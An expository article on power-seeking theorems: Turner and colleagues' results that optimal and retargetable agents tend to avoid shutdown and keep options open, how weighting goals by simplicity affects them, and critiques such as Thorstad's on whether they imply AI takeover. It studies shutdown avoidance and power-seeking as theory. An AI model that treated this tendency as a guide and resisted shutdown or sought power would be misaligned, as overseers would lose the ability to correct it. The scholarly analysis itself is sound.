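# Power-seeking theorems when simple reward functions count for more

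## Reward functions, options and description length

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions are best across a large class of possible goals. They grew out of an informal argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an agent with almost any goal does better if it stays in operation, gathers resources and keeps its options open, so agents with quite different goals should behave alike in these respects. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made a version of this argument precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They represented an agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of an environment. They proved that in many environments where shutdown is possible, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep a range of options available.

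"Most" in that result comes from counting all the versions of a reward function made by shuffling which state receives which number, with each version counted equally. Turner and colleagues remark in a footnote that some versions may in practice be likelier goals than others. A goal that fits on one line of code looks like a better candidate for a real agent's goal than one that needs a million lines. Even if most goals favour keeping options open, those goals may not hold most of the probability if simple goals are likelier than complicated ones. Counting can't settle this, because simple goals are a tiny minority of all goals and could differ from the rest in any way.

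### The environment and the agent

The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. Each process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Turner and colleagues leave rewards out of the definition so that they can hold the environment fixed and vary the goal.

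A policy tells the agent which action to take in each state. To compare policies one needs a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the future counts. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its return is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state. Every reward function has at least one. When γ is close to 0 the agent cares about little beyond the next state. At γ = 1 the sum may be infinite, so Turner and colleagues look at average reward per step over the long run, and then rewards that the agent collects only in passing drop out altogether. What remains is where the agent ends up. Often that is a terminal state, meaning a state that every action leads straight back to. Shutdown is the natural example: once off, the agent stays off.

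A very small environment is enough to show how the theorems work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a stripped-down Pac-Man who can die to a ghost at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. With the ghost replaced by an off switch, the agent begins in a start state with two actions. One leads to "off", a terminal state. The other, "continue", leads to a stop-over state, where the agent chooses between "cherry" and "apple", both terminal as well. Continuing is the power-seeking action here, in the plain sense that it leads to a state from which the agent can still achieve a wider range of goals. (Turner and colleagues have a numerical measure of this, POWER, which averages the best achievable reward over many reward functions.)

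Suppose the rewards are IID, meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that this distribution is continuous, so ties have probability zero. At γ = 1, the agent heads for the state with the largest reward among R(off), R(cherry) and R(apple). Each is equally likely to be the largest, so continuing is optimal with probability 2/3, whichever continuous distribution the rewards come from.

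The figure of 2/3 needs the condition γ = 1. For lower discount rates the reward of the stop-over state counts too, and a little algebra shows that continuing is better exactly when

(1 − γ)·R(stop-over) + γ·max(R(cherry), R(apple)) > R(off).

If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent continues with probability 1/2 + γ/6. This probability is 1/2 for an agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) and 0.65 for one with γ = 0.9, and it approaches the familiar 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

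The result also depends on the IID assumption, and this dependence matters more. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action as the probability that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution, and they allow any distribution. If all the probability is on the single reward function that gives a reward of 1 at "off" and 0 elsewhere, continuing is optimal with probability 0, even though the environment is the same. Any claim about what agents will probably do therefore assumes something about which goals are probable, and "simple goals are more likely" can't be tested until it is stated as a distribution.

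### Description length

The usual way to make "simple" exact comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. An object is simple if a short computer program outputs it. Fix a universal machine U, that is, a computer able to simulate every other computer. This is the reference machine. The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is

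K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p with U(p) = x.

Programs output strings, so a reward function must be coded as a string before its description length can be measured. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) does this for objects of every kind by fixing a default coding and measuring the coded version. For a reward function, one can list the states in a fixed order and write their rewards as fractions. K(R) is then the description length of that table. Because there are only countably many programs, a reward drawn from a continuous distribution is almost surely a number that no program can output. A distribution built on programs therefore hardly overlaps with the continuous IID distribution of the example. Ties between outcomes, which had probability zero under the continuous distribution, can now have substantial probability.

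In an environment with 1,000 states and rewards of 0 or 1, a reward function is a string of 1,000 bits. The one that gives zero reward in every state is a string of 1,000 zeros. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, bound the description length of n zeros by log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2, which here is about 17 bits plus the constant. Hardly any reward functions have such short descriptions. At most 2^m strings have a description of m bits or fewer, so of the 2^1000 reward functions, at most one in 2^100, or roughly one in 10^30, can be described in 900 bits or fewer. The great majority have no description much shorter than the full table, so they determine the result when every reward function counts equally.

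An important technical condition on the machine is that its valid programs form a prefix-free set, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. This lets the machine tell where each program ends. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate prefix-free codes with the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111, which stand for the numbers 1 to 4. The sequence 0111100 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0, which gives 1, 4, 2, 1.

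By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs in a prefix-free set is at most 1. For the four code words, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Without the prefix-free condition, these terms couldn't be used as probabilities, because there are 2^n strings of length n, so the strings of each length would add 1 to the sum.

### The simplicity prior

Kraft's inequality makes it possible to treat 2^(−length) as the probability of a program. The simplicity prior gives each reward function the combined weight of all the programs that output it:

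m(R) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p with U(p) = R,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. There is a concrete way to think of this. Feed the machine a sequence of fair coin flips, one bit at a time, for as long as it keeps reading. Then m(R) is the probability that it halts with R as its output. Every extra bit in a program halves the program's weight.

A toy example shows how such a weighting can affect the off switch. A machine has only three programs that output reward functions, and each function gives a reward of 1 at one terminal state ("off", "cherry" or "apple") and 0 everywhere else. If all three programs have the same length, the three goals get equal weight, and continuing is optimal with probability 2/3, as before. If the program for "off" has 2 bits and the other two have 4 bits each, the weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16. This two-bit difference gives "off" two thirds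 of the total weight, so the probability that continuing is optimal falls to 1/3. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and whether its short ones favour "off", the fruit or neither depends on the machine and on how the states are coded.

(The toy weights add up to 3/8, not 1, and the real prior has the same feature. Some coin-flip sequences make the machine run for ever, and others make it output things that are not reward functions for the environment in question. Dividing by the total mends this. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, an encyclopedia article, warn that the division has theoretical costs of its own, but the odds between one set of goals and another stay the same either way.)

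What follows uses three further theorems about K and m, but not their proofs. The standard textbook, Li and Vitányi's *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2019), treats the theory in full.

By the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin published in 1974, m(R) equals 2^(−K(R)) up to a constant factor. The shortest program for a reward function therefore contributes at least a fixed fraction of the function's total weight, however many longer programs also produce it. This lets Grünwald and Vitányi define m as 2^(−K), and one can usually reason about the shortest description alone. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also has a version of the theorem for a machine with side information on a separate read-only tape. This version suits goals rather well because the tape can hold a description of the environment, so the program has to specify only the rewards.

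By the invariance theorem, replacing U with another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every object. Grünwald and Vitányi explain this with two programming languages, LISP and Java. Putting a Java-to-LISP translator, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for R gives a LISP program for R that is longer by a fixed amount, which depends only on the translator. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant need not be small, though, and a ten-bit difference in K changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

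Dominance, also due to Levin, is the property that for any computable probability distribution f, there is a constant c > 0 such that m(R) ≥ c·f(R) for every R. The constant is roughly 2^(−K(f)), so it is larger when f has a shorter description. In the off-switch example, let f draw each state's reward independently from a fine grid of fractions, which is as close to the IID case as a computable table can come. Continuing is optimal with probability of about 2/3 under f, so the goals that make it optimal must have a total weight of at least about c·2/3 under m. Dominance therefore rules out a total weight of zero, but it does not establish that most of the weight favors continuing. If c were 2^(−20), for example, the guaranteed weight would be less than one in a million.

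No program can compute K for every input, and m is not computable either; programs can only approach K from above and m from below. Nobody is therefore going to evaluate the simplicity prior for a real environment, but one can prove bounds or calculate with toy machines like the one above.

### Why anyone would weight goals this way

The traditional argument for m is about prediction. Suppose an unknown process produces a hundred 1s in a row. Hutter and colleagues point out that fair coin flips would produce this string with probability 2^(−100), the same as any other string of that length, yet everybody suspects a simple mechanism behind it. The simplicity prior quantifies that suspicion by giving every computable hypothesis some weight and, following Occam's razor, giving simpler ones more. Hutter observes that any decreasing function of K would satisfy Occam's razor. The specific choice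 of 2^(−K) rests on the coin-flip picture and on dominance, which makes m a fairly cautious choice for someone who believes that a computable process picks the goal but doesn't know which process.

A preference for simplicity among hypotheses does not automatically carry over to goals. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes Occam's razor proper, the substantive claim that things that are simple by some independent standard are more likely, from the habit of calling whatever is likely "simple". Only the first is informative, and applying it to goals requires a reason to think that whatever gives agents their goals favours short descriptions.

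The best reason to give simple reward functions more weight applies to goals that an agent represents explicitly. If a person has to write the goal down, or the agent has to store it as a formula to consult when planning, the goal must fit the space and effort available. People write rules such as "one point per pellet" instead of listing an arbitrary reward for every configuration of a large environment, and even the longer reward functions in use are far shorter than the full tables of rewards they define. For learned systems, Carlsmith gives the related reason that a simpler algorithm leaves more of a neural network's parameters free for other uses.

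Neither reason yields exactly 2^(−K), and the first can also favor longer programs, since designers want a reward function that is good and not merely short. Turner and colleagues have the same reservation about counting reward functions equally, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so their choice is not arbitrary. Still, a preference for short programs surely describes the goals people write down better than an even spread over 2^1000 tables does.

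## Equal weight on every relabelling of a goal

The 2/3 in the off-switch example depends on IID rewards, and so did the theorems in the first version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, from 2019. This is a serious restriction, since no designer chooses a goal by drawing a separate random number for every state. In the 2021 version, Turner and colleagues dropped the IID assumption. They start from any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and compare it with its relabellings. This made the theorems far more general, but "most" now means something weaker than "probably".

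### POWER

Turner and colleagues take over from philosophy the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure starts from the optimal value V*(s, γ), the highest expected return the agent can get from state s under a given reward function R. Averaging this over a distribution D of reward functions gives a first measure of how useful it is to be in s. It needs two corrections. The agent collects R(s) just for being in s, whatever it does next, so that reward has to come off. And returns grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so a factor has to bring them back to the scale of a single step's reward. The result is

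POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

In the paper's small environment, the agent can move from its starting state to a terminal state, a left room or a right room, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in one inner state indefinitely but must leave the other after one step.

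With IID rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, the terminal state has POWER 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward there forever and the average draw is 1/2. An inner state of the right room has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The lasting state of the left room has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because an agent that prefers the other state can be there only every second step. The off-switch environment has the same two main values, 1/2 at "off" and 2/3 at the stop-over state.

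An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average. For a patient agent, differences in POWER come almost entirely from irreversible choices. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most the range of the rewards times (1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

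Like optimality probabilities, these POWER values depend on the distribution D. If D allows only the reward function with 1 at the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, the terminal state has POWER 1 and the right room has POWER 0. The claim that shutdown offers less power than the right room therefore needs a definition of "less" that does not depend on choosing a D that favors the claim.

### Orbits and "most"

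The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained from it by permuting states. The off-switch environment has five states (start, stop-over, off, cherry and apple), so a reward function with five different values has 5! = 120 members in its orbit. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has only five members in its orbit.

Turner and colleagues then define "most" by comparing counts within each orbit. Continuing is at least as good as shutting down for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make continuing strictly better as make shutdown strictly better. Ties are not counted. The counts below are for γ = 1, when only the three terminal states matter.

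| Reward function | Size of orbit | Continuing strictly better | Shutdown strictly better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at one state, 0 elsewhere | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 at two states, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 at three states, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 at four states, 0 elsewhere | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Five different values | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

The ties in the first row come from the members whose only reward is at the start or the stop-over state, where the agent just passes through. The last row has no ties, but they are common among simple reward functions like these, because goals with short descriptions tend to repeat the same few values.

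A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions produced by applying each permutation of the states to every reward function in it. Under an IID distribution, the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same distribution, so permuting the states changes nothing and the orbit has one member. A claim that holds for at least half of that orbit must hold for the distribution itself, so the 2021 theorems include the earlier IID results as a special case.

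### The involution argument

The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with one that favours continuing, because counting orbits one at a time would not give a general theorem.

Each policy produces a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. An action's option set is the set of lists produced by policies that take it. At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues instead use the long-run share of time spent in each state. Shutting down then gives a single list, with 1 at "off", and continuing gives two main lists, one with 1 at "cherry" and the other with 1 at "apple".

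An option set B contains a copy of an option set A if some permutation φ of the states turns every list in A into a list in B. The permutation must be an involution, meaning it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone, so applying it twice changes nothing. In this example, swapping "off" with "cherry" is such a permutation.

Now write best(A, R) for the highest return available in A under R, and φR for the relabelled reward function.

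1. Relabelling the lists and the rewards together changes no return, so best(φA, φR) = best(A, R).
2. The relabelled options φA all lie in B. Hence best(B, φR) ≥ best(A, R).
3. Because φ undoes itself, best(A, φR) = best(φA, R), and this is at most best(B, R).
4. Suppose R strictly favours A, so that best(A, R) > best(B, R). Steps 2 and 3 then give best(B, φR) ≥ best(A, R) > best(B, R) ≥ best(A, φR). So φR strictly favours B.
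5. Different reward functions have different partners under φ. Every orbit therefore has at least as many members favouring B as favouring A.

With rewards of 5 at "off", 1 at "cherry" and 3 at "apple", the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards at "off" and "cherry" makes it continue. The swap matches every reward function whose largest value is at "off" with one whose largest value is at "cherry". Reward functions whose largest value is at "apple" make the agent continue both before and after the swap, so the split is two to one in favour of continuing rather than even.

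The argument doesn't depend on how likely R or φR is, or on how either came to be the agent's goal, so it works for every reward function but can't yield a probability.

### Three theorems and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate. Suppose that, at some state, the option set of action a contains a copy of the option set of action b. If the agent cannot return to that state after taking b, then a is at least as POWER-seeking as b for most distributions with bounded rewards. If the agent can get from that state to anything reachable through a or b only by taking a, b or an equivalent action there, then a is optimal at least as often as b for most distributions. Neither conclusion holds with a and b swapped if γ is strictly between 0 and 1 and a offers an option outside the copy that is the unique best one for some reward function.

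In the paper's small environment, the proposition applies to the two rooms, so going right tends to be optimal over going left at every discount rate. But exact copies are rare, and even the small off-switch environment has none for γ below 1. A list for shutting down has entries at two states, start and off, while every list for continuing has entries at three or more, because the agent passes through the stop-over state. A permutation can't change the number of entries, so it can't turn a list for shutting down into one for continuing.

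Theorem 6.13 avoids this difficulty by considering only the long run. It sets γ = 1 and compares two sets of long-run patterns the agent can bring about, D and D′. If D contains a copy of D′, then for most distributions, ending up in D is optimal at least as often as ending up in D′. The two sets must also share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best, because otherwise the swap might improve a third pattern and break the pairing. As before, the reverse claim fails if D has an extra pattern, outside the copy, that is uniquely best for some reward function.

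The claims about shutdown rest on Corollary 6.14. Suppose an agent can reach at least two different states with certainty and stay in each of them for ever, and let x be one of these states. Then for most distributions, an agent that maximises average reward ends up somewhere other than x at least as often as in x. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim fails. The proof swaps x with one of the others and applies Theorem 6.13, with D′ containing only x and D containing everything else. D and D′ together cover every pattern, so the theorem's extra condition holds automatically.

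If x is the shutdown state, an agent that ends up elsewhere never entered x, because it could not have left. So for most reward functions, in the orbit sense, the agent avoids shutdown. The conclusion is weaker if x is a state the agent can leave. For example, a robot may pause in the middle of a room and move on, and the corollary only implies that it tends not to stay there for good.

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man at a moment when going left means running into a ghost. They treat the "game over" screen, which shows the final arrangement of the maze, as a terminal state. The player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns by going another way, so most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. The corollary does not imply that the player tends to survive, because each way of dying leaves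 its own final screen, and the patterns reachable by going another way include all the later deaths. Suppose the off-switch environment had three separate "off" states besides the two fruits. The agent would be unlikely to end up in any particular one of them, but under IID rewards it would shut down in one of the three with probability 3/5.

The corollary also doesn't determine which action the agent takes on the way. Suppose there are four states in a row, the last of them shutdown, and the agent can stay put or move forward but never back. With IID uniform rewards and γ = 1, staying in the first state keeps POWER at 4/5, the average of the largest of four draws, and moving on lowers it to 3/4. Moving on is still optimal with probability 3/4, since the best state is usually one of the three ahead. Turner and colleagues give a similar counterexample in an appendix, where the action with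 less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. They therefore restrict the claim to forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. At a fork, the action with the larger set tends to be optimal and tends to seek POWER.

These results guarantee no more than half of each orbit. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), guarantees larger proportions and extends the results to agents that are not optimal.

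### Counting and probability

Turner and colleagues compare their definition to a vote among the members of an orbit, in which every vote has equal weight. They concede in a footnote that equal weights may be unrealistic. The problem with equal weights is easiest to see with the toy machine from the previous section, which gave "off" two thirds of the weight and "cherry" and "apple" one sixth each.

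That distribution has an orbit like any other. One can place the weight of 2/3 at any of five states and the two weights of 1/6 at any two of the remaining four, which makes 30 distributions. At γ = 1, continuing is likelier to be optimal than shutdown under 18 of them, shutdown is likelier under 8, and the remaining 4 are tied. So the theorem holds. But the machine's own distribution is one of the 8, and under it the agent shuts down with probability 2/3. Knowing that most relabellings of a simplicity prior favour continuing tells us nothing about the prior itself unless we have some reason to think it is a typical member of its orbit. A simplicity prior is about as far from a randomly chosen member as a distribution can be, because the whole point of it is to single out certain goals. (Turner's 2021 theorem for simplicity priors was an attempt to close this gap.)

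Turner and colleagues reply, in effect, that good intentions may not be enough, because designers may still find it hard to identify members of an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. They may well be right, but this is a conjecture about how people and training processes choose goals, and the orbit count provides no evidence for it.

### Randomly moving ghosts

The similarity condition requires the numbers in the lists to match exactly, so it can easily fail when the environment is partly random. Suppose one ghost in Pac-Man always moves at random, and the ghosts' positions are part of the state. If the player walks into a ghost on the next move, the game is certain to reach one particular final screen, which gives a list with a single 1 in it. After any other move, no particular screen is certain, so none of the lists has a single 1. No permutation turns the first kind of list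 into the second, so neither Theorem 6.13 nor Corollary 6.14 applies. The original game doesn't have this problem when ghosts can kill the player, because its ghosts move at random only while they are blue and harmless.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their discussion, where they write that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity requirement hard to meet, and leave sets that are "almost similar" to future work. One might hope that a little noise spoils only the proof. A small change to the off-switch environment shows that it can do more than that. Let the agent at the stop-over state get the fruit it chooses with probability 0.9 and the other fruit with probability 0.1. Under uniform IID rewards and γ = 1, continuing is optimal with probability

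0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63,

hardly less than before. But take the reward function that gives 1 to every state except "cherry", which gets 0. Shutdown now earns 1 and continuing earns at most 0.9. The same happens if the zero is at "apple". Continuing is strictly better only if the zero is at "off", and the other two members of the orbit are tied. Shutdown wins this orbit by two to one, so the claim that continuing is at least as good for most reward functions is false here, not merely unproved.

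With the noise, the tendency still holds on average but is no longer guaranteed for every orbit. This is a problem because that guarantee was what made the 2021 theorems better than the IID version. The orbit that violates it is simple, built from a reward function that can be written in one line.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Even if the symmetries hold and the counting is fair, avoiding a terminal state is far from the scenario that made people interested in these theorems, in which an artificial agent takes control away from humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not establish that scenario. According to Thorstad, the argument for catastrophe needs a claim called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which states that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values so far that success would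 permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

The first complaint is that the theorems support the claim that agents avoid shutdown, which gives them no reason to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown only helps explain why people can't simply switch off an agent that is already trying to disempower them. Turner and colleagues connect the two with a conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that more options for the agent need not mean fewer people, and cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humans could itself close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. POWER is also only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent can want for a harmless purpose such as saving whales.

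This reading of the theorems seems right, and Turner and colleagues concede most of it. They write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The small environments contain no other agents who could lose power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is an important truth in the wider idea that power is useful for many goals, and sets out a more general version of it in decision theory. But it suggests that such results will predict behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. The prediction therefore depends on what opportunities an agent has, and counting orbits does not provide that information.

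Thorstad's second challenge uses the counting argument against itself. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave, and once inside it can move from any state to any other. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of both rooms in the paper's environment, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions make it optimal to go there. With a hundred dream states, two fruits, IID rewards and γ = 1, the agent would go to Dreamland about 98% of the time. If we accept this argument, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them alike, but that means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

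The second answer is surely the better one, but it means giving up equal weight for the members of an orbit. It amounts to saying that reward functions which treat similar states alike are likelier than those which scatter rewards arbitrarily. The same problem already arose with the Pac-Man screens, because whether "shutdown" is one state or a thousand depends on how finely the modeller describes it.

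(In setting up these examples Thorstad derives shutdown avoidance at every discount rate from Proposition 6.9. The proposition does not give that result in the paper's environment, for the reason that blocked it in the off-switch case: entering a room means passing through its entrance, so the lists don't match. Corollary 6.14 gives it for average reward only. None of the objections depends on this.)

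The last challenge is the one closest to the weighting of goals. Suppose an agent has a reward of 3 at the terminal state, 2 at the inner states of the left room, 1 at those of the right room and 0 elsewhere. It shuts itself down, but if the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s, it goes right instead. Thorstad calls facts about the swapped version "motivationally inert", because the agent maximises the rewards it has. They would bear on its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with the swapped rewards. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With blackmail added at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them put a crime on top, but nobody would conclude that the person had a 75% chance of turning out a criminal.

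In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) similarly objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers and so show at most that designers should use some judgement. Both points count against equal weights, but they do not show which unequal weights to use instead. The old lady example is persuasive because we know a good deal about how people acquire their values, but we know much less about how trained systems acquire theirs. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent with imperfect training data to reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is also a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorems can neither support nor refute it.

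## Agents that are not optimal but can be retargeted

The theorems so far concern optimal policies, but nobody trains a perfectly optimal agent for anything complicated. The involution argument uses optimality only to ensure that when two outcomes swap rewards, the agent's choice switches with them. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure with this property retargetable, and they prove that retargetability is enough for the argument to hold.

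The function p(X | θ) describes a decision procedure by giving the probability that the agent ends up in a set of outcomes X when its goal parameter is θ. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else that permutations can rearrange. In the off-switch environment, let A contain only "off", and let B contain "cherry" and "apple". A goal is A-choosing if it makes the agent more likely to end up in A than in B, and B-choosing if the reverse holds.

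### Six arrangements of three utilities

Turner and Tadepalli assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible ways. The last four columns give the probability that the agent continues to a fruit.

| Off | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
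| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximiser takes the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimiser takes the one with the lowest. The Boltzmann agent takes each outcome with a probability proportional to e^utility, so it sometimes takes a worse outcome, though rarely when the gaps in utility are this large. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

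The first three agents favour survival in four of the six arrangements. The satisficer favours it in only two and is indifferent in the other four, although the caption to Turner and Tadepalli's table gives two thirds for all four procedures. Their theorem still covers the satisficer, because no arrangement makes it favour "off". Each column adds up to 4, so if the six arrangements are equally likely, all four agents continue with probability 2/3. These procedures depend only on an outcome's utility, not on its name, so each outcome gets the same share of the choices over the six arrangements.

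This weakens the case for thinking that an agent that settles for "good enough" would be safer than a maximiser. If there are 999 outcomes besides "off", all 1,000 meet the satisficer's threshold, and it chooses among them uniformly at random, it shuts down one time in a thousand. Lowering the threshold doesn't make shutdown more likely than any other acceptable outcome.

An agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random also continues with probability 2/3. If it instead picks at random between the two actions in the start state, it ends up at "off" half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

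Their example of a procedure that doesn't qualify is a "stubborn" one, which chooses A whatever the goal. It would have a zero in every row of the table, however the utilities were rearranged.

### The definition and the count

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every goal that leads it to choose A into one that leads it to choose B. Then, as in the 2021 theorems, at least as many goals in every orbit lead it to choose B as lead it to choose A.

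The stronger property is n-fold retargetability. Let Θ be the set of allowed goals, which need not contain every relabelling of its members. Definition 3.5 requires that for each orbit there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every A-choosing goal θ in the part of the orbit inside Θ:

1. Each φᵢ·θ is B-choosing.
2. Each φᵢ·θ is itself an allowed goal, that is, a member of Θ.
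3. Different permutations never produce the same goal: φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j and θ′ is an A-choosing allowed goal in the same orbit.

Theorem 3.6 then states that every orbit inside Θ contains at least n times as many B-choosing goals as A-choosing ones. The proof starts with an orbit that contains k A-choosing goals. Applying φ₁ to them gives k different goals, since a permutation never sends two goals to the same one. By conditions 1 and 2, these are all B-choosing and allowed. The same is true for φ₂ through φₙ, and by condition 3 the n sets of goals don't overlap. So the orbit contains at least nk B-choosing goals.

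For the maximiser in the table, the A-choosing goals are the first two rows. Swapping "off" with "cherry" turns them into the third and fifth rows, and swapping "off" with "apple" turns them into the sixth and fourth. Those are four different rows, so n = 2.

Checking the conditions one goal at a time would be impractical in a large environment, so Turner and Tadepalli prove that they hold for any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. The result requires that B contain n copies of A, and that each copying permutation leave the other copies and the whole set of options unchanged. The proof follows the involution argument but replaces best returns with choice probabilities. Condition 3 holds because after the i-th permutation the agent is more likely to choose the i-th copy than any other copy, so two different permutations can't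 lead to the same goal. The result covers everything in the table, as well as agents that choose the best of a few randomly drawn options.

Counting several copies also strengthens the older results for optimal agents. In the small environment with two rooms, the agent can stay forever in the terminal state or in any of three other states. Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding the terminal state is optimal for at least half of every orbit. Counting three copies raises the guaranteed share to three quarters.

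The name "retargetable" is slightly misleading. The definition's condition applies only to A-choosing goals, so a procedure that has none qualifies automatically. Random choice of outcomes therefore qualifies, as would an agent that chose the cherry whatever its goal. The theorem excludes a bias towards A that changing the goal cannot overcome.

It also matters what the permutations rearrange. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge begins on a platform with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is 4-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider a case where every action except "down" is fatal. The theorem then implies that this agent tends to die, by at least four to one in each orbit, whereas an agent with rewards on final outcomes would tend to climb down and live.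 Retargetability leads to power-seeking only if the goal is about outcomes and surviving makes more of them available.

### Leaving the first room

The same game provides Turner and Tadepalli's main example of a learning agent. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are so rare that learning algorithms long struggled with the game. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether training tends to produce agents that leave the first room. Their answer is a partly informal argument based on the map of the game and other researchers' published results, and they didn't run an experiment of their own.

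In this version, the agent receives a reward only at the end of an episode, based on the items it holds then. The goal parameter is a list of four numbers, one for each kind of item. This parameter is an input to training, and the trained agent may pursue a different goal. Retargetability is therefore a property of the training process, not of the trained agent whose power-seeking is being studied.

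DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on the game in published experiments. It therefore never picked up the first key, which it needed to leave the first room and reach all the other items. Whether a sword is worth 2 points or 200, DQN receives the same zeros during training and learns the same behaviour, so no permutation of the four values can get it out of the room. Like the procedure that always chooses A, DQN can't be retargeted in this game, in its case because it explores too poorly.

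Now take an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword, and suppose that the four values are positive and all different. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, or it would have gone to fetch the sword. Swapping the two values makes it leave, so the algorithm is simply retargetable. (Turner and Tadepalli add that the agent could finish with both items. An agent that discovered this would always leave, since two positive values add up to more than one, so the swap is needed only for a learner that overlooks the combination.)

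For an agent that finds the best final inventory on the whole level, they prove a ratio of three to one in favor of leaving. The agent can stay and finish with only a key, but it must leave to finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that has solved the game, to be highly retargetable too, because it can find distant rooms and remember how to return to them.

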